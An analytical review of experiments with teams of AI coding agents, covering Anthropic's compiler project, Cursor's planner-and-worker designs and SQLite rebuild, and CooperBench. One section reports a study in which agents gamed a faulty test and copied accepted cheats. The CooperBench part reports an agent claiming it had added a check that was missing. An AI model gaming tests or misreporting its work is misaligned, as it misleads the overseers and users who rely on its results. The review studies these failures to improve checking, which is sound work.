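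On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. According to ZenML's summary of Anthropic's post, the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. The team may well have done better mostly because it read more. We can't tell from the comparison with a chat how many more tokens it used than Opus 4 alone, since a single agent doing research also uses far more than a chat.

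The advantage seems to be smaller with newer models. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that subagents improved Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The 2025 gain was measured on a different test, so the two aren't directly comparable.

### Restarting from a progress file

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a method for coding projects too long for one context. An initializer agent first turns the request into a list of features and sets up the project. Each later session starts with an empty context, reads a progress file and the project's Git history, makes some progress and updates the file. Git is a program that records every change to a set of files and merges changes from different people.

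The method was a response to failures in agents that lost their memory between sessions. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), these agents left features incomplete, repeated earlier work or declared the project finished too soon. The feature list gives each new session a clear next step. The agents also used the app through an automated browser, which can reveal that a button does nothing even when the code looks right.

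Some of these restarts made up for a weakness in one model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work early as it approached its context limit, so the engineers made it restart with an empty context. The later Opus 4.5 didn't need these restarts. By March 2026 Anthropic had moved to three agents, one to plan, one to build and one to evaluate the result.

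### Sixteen agents and a compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch in two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. In an average session, an agent read a million tokens and wrote 70,000, which cost about $10.

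No agent was in charge. Each one chose a task, usually the most obvious one left, and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's, and a new session began with an empty context. The code, Git's history and the progress notes preserved the state of the project between sessions.

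Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He kept their output to a few lines, because pages of results would fill an agent's context. Claude also has no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when something that used to work had broken. Different agents got different samples, so the group still covered everything.

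While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, every agent could choose a different one. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he knew was correct. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. This let agents look for different bugs in different files, though they later also had to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

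The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code. It could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It also had serious gaps:

- It relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of producing a program, were still unreliable.
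- The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

By the end, new features and fixes often broke something that already worked. Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change, but he couldn't remove several of the limitations, and he thought the project was close to the most Opus could do.

The agents wrote about 1,400 tokens for every line in the finished compiler, while a line of code might contain a dozen. The rest were reasoning, commands, notes and code that was later replaced. A single agent would also have written many of these extra tokens, so the figure doesn't measure how much dividing the work slowed the agents down.

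### Planners, workers and a web browser

Cursor, a company that makes coding software, tried agents with equal roles too, and they performed badly. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) reports that 20 agents sharing a coordination file did only as much work as two or three. Agents had to lock the file before updating it, and they held the lock too long or failed to release it. Carlini's agents locked one task at a time, so an unreleased lock blocked only that task. Cursor's agents also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

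Cursor then separated planning from coding. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the design Cursor had reached by February, a tree decomposition. A root planner divides the project and can hand a part to a subplanner, which can divide it again. Workers write the code without knowing about the larger project or talking to one another. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a note on what it did, any concerns and any unexpected findings. The note lets the worker report things nobody asked about, which Byrnes thought factored cognition would lose.

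Two kinds of quality control made things worse. One was an agent that had to approve all work before it joined the main code. Hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it, so Cursor removed it. The other was a rule that the code had to be fully correct before every change. One small error could stop the whole team, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady number of errors and recommended a final clean-up before release.

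The team's main project was a web browser. Hundreds of agents at a time worked for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code, making up to 1,000 changes an hour. Lin reports no standard test scores for the browser. Cursor did not intend it for outside use, and an early version's design could not be developed into a full browser. Feedbagel's *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents* summarises a critic's complaint that the company had implied success without enough evidence.

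### Rebuilding a database from its manual

Cursor's next account, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), had much better evidence. It compared the company's old team design with a new one. Agents in both designs had to build SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. They had no internet access and could not see the original program, its code or its tests. Cursor scored the results with millions of database queries whose correct answers were known, and did not tell the agents that this test existed. Staff also read the code to look for cheating.

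The new design still had planners and workers, but agents recorded design decisions in shared documents. Code that depended on a decision had to refer to its document. A neutral agent settled conflicting changes. Other agents reviewed the work, and some of them saw a worker's whole record while others saw only the code. Every agent started with a short guide that earlier agents had written and kept within a line limit.

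Cursor ran both designs with the same four combinations of models and the same time limit.

| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly at the four-hour cutoff | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Conflicting changes (Grok 4.5) | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file (Grok 4.5) | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages (Grok 4.5) | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code in the finished engine (Fable 5 planning) | 64,305 | 9,908 |

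The old Grok team had made 68,000 changes when Cursor stopped it after just under two hours. It made changes about 70 times as fast as the new team, but much of that work undid or repeated what other agents had done. The old team built three separate packages for the same query language. Counting changes, as the browser report did, is therefore a poor way to measure progress.

All four new teams eventually answered every query correctly. The cheapest used Opus 4.8 to plan and Cursor's inexpensive Composer 2.5 to write the code. It cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. The most expensive used GPT-5.5 for everything and cost $10,565, of which $9,373 went on workers. The cheapest team's success fits the result with agent skills, where small models did well at subtasks that someone had already specified in detail.

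The comparison can't show which of Cursor's changes helped, because the company made many at once, and Lin reports only one run of each combination. Cursor had also chosen this task because the old design had struggled with it. A database can answer every query correctly and still be slow or lose data in a crash. Lin gives no score for a single agent, so the results show that one way of organising a team is better than another, but they don't show that the job needed a team.

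### Why the tests matter so much

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt described even larger projects in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the post that prompted the exchange about decomposed time horizons. He expected that by the end of the year, AI would have a 50% chance of completing some software tasks that take a person years or decades, provided the tasks are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas.

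He based this partly on his own projects, in which software directed Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly by dividing up the work. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of the post, reports that in two of these projects the agents rebuilt large existing programs, work that would have taken people 3 to 12 months. One came close to beating a complex commercial program on key measures.

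He says that when a task is easy to check, developers can train models on it more easily, and a finished model can keep working on it because it can see and correct its own mistakes.

Tests also make the work easier to divide, since each failing test is a ready-made subtask for a newcomer, who can stop when it passes. If everyone has to run the tests before handing over, fewer mistakes reach the next worker. In Ought's relay, one wrong line remained at the end of a chain of 41 players because the only automatic check was on the final answer.

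Carlini's trouble with the kernel is the best evidence for this among the demonstrations. The agents and the project stayed the same, but 16 agents did no better than one until he replaced a single large test with many smaller ones.

Agents tend to neglect whatever the tests leave out. Cursor's browser agents paid too little attention to speed until Lin gave them explicit requirements and time limits. METR (2025) found that working code is often not usable as it stands, and warned that automatic scores may overstate how useful AI is on ordinary work.

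### Two agents with overlapping features

In a controlled test of teamwork, two agents did much worse than one. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source projects. Each task has two features that affect the same or related parts of the code. When two agents worked together, each got one feature to build and its own copy of the project. They could message each other at any time but could not see each other's files. When both had finished, software merged their changes and ran the tests for both features.

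Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that had to add both features.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop would happen even without harder coordination if each extra agent brought another feature that could fail. If two independent features each succeed 83% of the time, both succeed about 69% of the time. At the same rate, three would all succeed about 57% of the time and four about 47%. The actual figures for three and four agents were lower, so adding agents probably also made coordination harder.

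Messages took up to a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, edits conflicted 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But the agents' agreements were mostly about who would edit which lines. In one failure, two agents kept to separate lines but never discussed what values their code should use, so the parts did not work together. Soylent's workers had the same problem when two cuts, each sensible on its own, made a sentence inconsistent.

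Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42% of them, one agent had explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent said it had added a check at particular lines, and its partner relied on this because it had no way to look, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% failed because the agents communicated poorly, such as by leaving questions unanswered.

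An earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Cemri and colleagues, covered a wider range of agent teams. It sorted 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor design of the system and its instructions, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. Most of the failures in CooperBench belong to the second group.

The CooperBench and compiler results conflict less than they seem to. Carlini's agents merged their work after every task, so if one didn't do what it had promised, a test would soon fail and another agent could fix the problem. In CooperBench, the work was merged only once, after both agents had stopped. Khatua and colleagues also chose features that were likely to conflict, while Carlini's agents could usually pick separate tasks. The lone agent in CooperBench could read both feature descriptions, while each member of a pair saw only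 one. The benchmark measures how well agents coordinate when they can't see each other's work, a situation that a project can partly avoid by merging often.

### Eight agents on a small website

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied team size from 1 to 32 agents on eight small web applications, such as a library catalogue. Teams of around eight used the fewest tokens per agent, and larger teams used more. The researchers call eight the most efficient size, but the total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size. If one agent uses 1,000 tokens and eight use 4,000 between them, the amount per agent has halved but the total has quadrupled. The researchers also did not report how good the applications were in this part of the study, so the results don't show that eight agents are a better choice than one.

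Wu and colleagues then tested a structured team, in which a coordinator assigns specialised jobs and combines the results, on five applications. It completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system of agents with fixed roles, but used four times as many tokens. Against Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, the results were close:

| | Structured team | Claude Code |
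|---|---|---|
| Functions completed | 85.7% | 82.0% |
| Tokens | 7,437 | 7,280 |
| Seconds | 214.5 | 159.7 |

With only five applications, a difference of 3.7 points could easily be chance. The token averages are also doubtful, because they include one application for which Claude Code supposedly used 1,174 tokens to produce 1,070 working lines of code, barely one token per line. The applications averaged about 700 lines, small enough for one agent to handle, so a team had little to gain.

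### Cheating that passes between agents

Agents that share their work can also pick up bad behavior from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents got programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

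Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who could see only honest work.

Some agents cheated without having seen an example of cheating. Of 68 agents working alone who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents who were given an empty team record and not told this, 4 cheated.

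Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. The rejected code stayed in the record, where agents could see how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Warnings worked better if they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. Once the cheat had been accepted in the record, most agents cheated despite a warning.

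Vaid also tested whether the habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record:

| Who solved the new problem | Cheated, after an accepted cheat on the first problem | Cheated, after an empty record on the first problem |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| A fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

With 168 agents in each group, the seven-point difference between the fresh agents could be due to chance, so replacing the agent and passing on only notes removed most or all of the effect. This is a reason to keep handoffs narrow that did not come up in the takeover experiments. On a real project, however, the next agent also inherits the code, which may still contain the cheat.

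In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When honest agents gave warnings, the share was 12% at the end. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so not all of the cheating was copied. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test led 14% of agents to cheat. The habit did not last here either, as none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

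The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the results don't mean that one company's models are immune to this. Every task had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments therefore show how easily cheating can spread once it starts, but they don't measure how often it starts in ordinary projects.

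Large coding teams are exposed to this because they rely heavily on tests and shared code. Carlini warned that if a test is flawed, Claude will solve the wrong problem. Vaid's results suggest that other agents may then copy that solution. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Cursor used hidden tests for SQLite to score the finished database, not to decide which changes to accept.

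### Which projects get published

Anthropic and Cursor sell the models or the software used in their demonstrations, so they have little reason to write about teams of agents that produced nothing useful. The published successes could be a small share of the attempts.

Both companies disclose some failures. Carlini had given the same compiler project to earlier Claude models, and none before Opus 4.6 produced a compiler that could handle large real programs. Lin describes several team designs that did not work. But Cursor dropped GPT-5.6 Sol from the SQLite comparison after it went into runaway spirals, because there was no time to adjust its instructions. And the SQLite code that Cursor released for inspection comes from an Opus 4.8 run that Cursor had graded only informally.

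The choice of projects probably matters more than the choice of runs. Compilers, browsers and databases have detailed public specifications and many existing versions, which models have probably seen in training. They also have large test suites, which Willison (2026) called "the cheat code" in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a comment on Cursor's browser. In *The Claude C Compiler*, the compiler engineer Chris Lattner (2026) judged Claude's compiler a competent textbook implementation. That is impressive for two weeks' work, but textbooks already explain how to divide a compiler into parts.

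The independent programmer kiankyars (2026) got a more modest result with a small group of agents that built a database like SQLite. The programmer coordinated them with Git, lock files and tests, much as Carlini had. The programmer called the result a "simulacrum" of SQLite's architecture and noted that it could not handle simultaneous operations.

Even selected successes show that such projects are possible. One compiler that builds Linux is enough to show that a relay of short sessions can produce one, however many other attempts failed. All four new teams eventually passed the hidden SQLite test in full, which is also hard to dismiss. But a developer can't learn from selected successes how often a team will succeed on a new project, or whether it would do better than a single agent. To find out, someone would have to choose the projects in advance, publish every run and give a single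 agent the same budget. To match Cursor's cheapest team on the SQLite manual, that budget would be $1,339.
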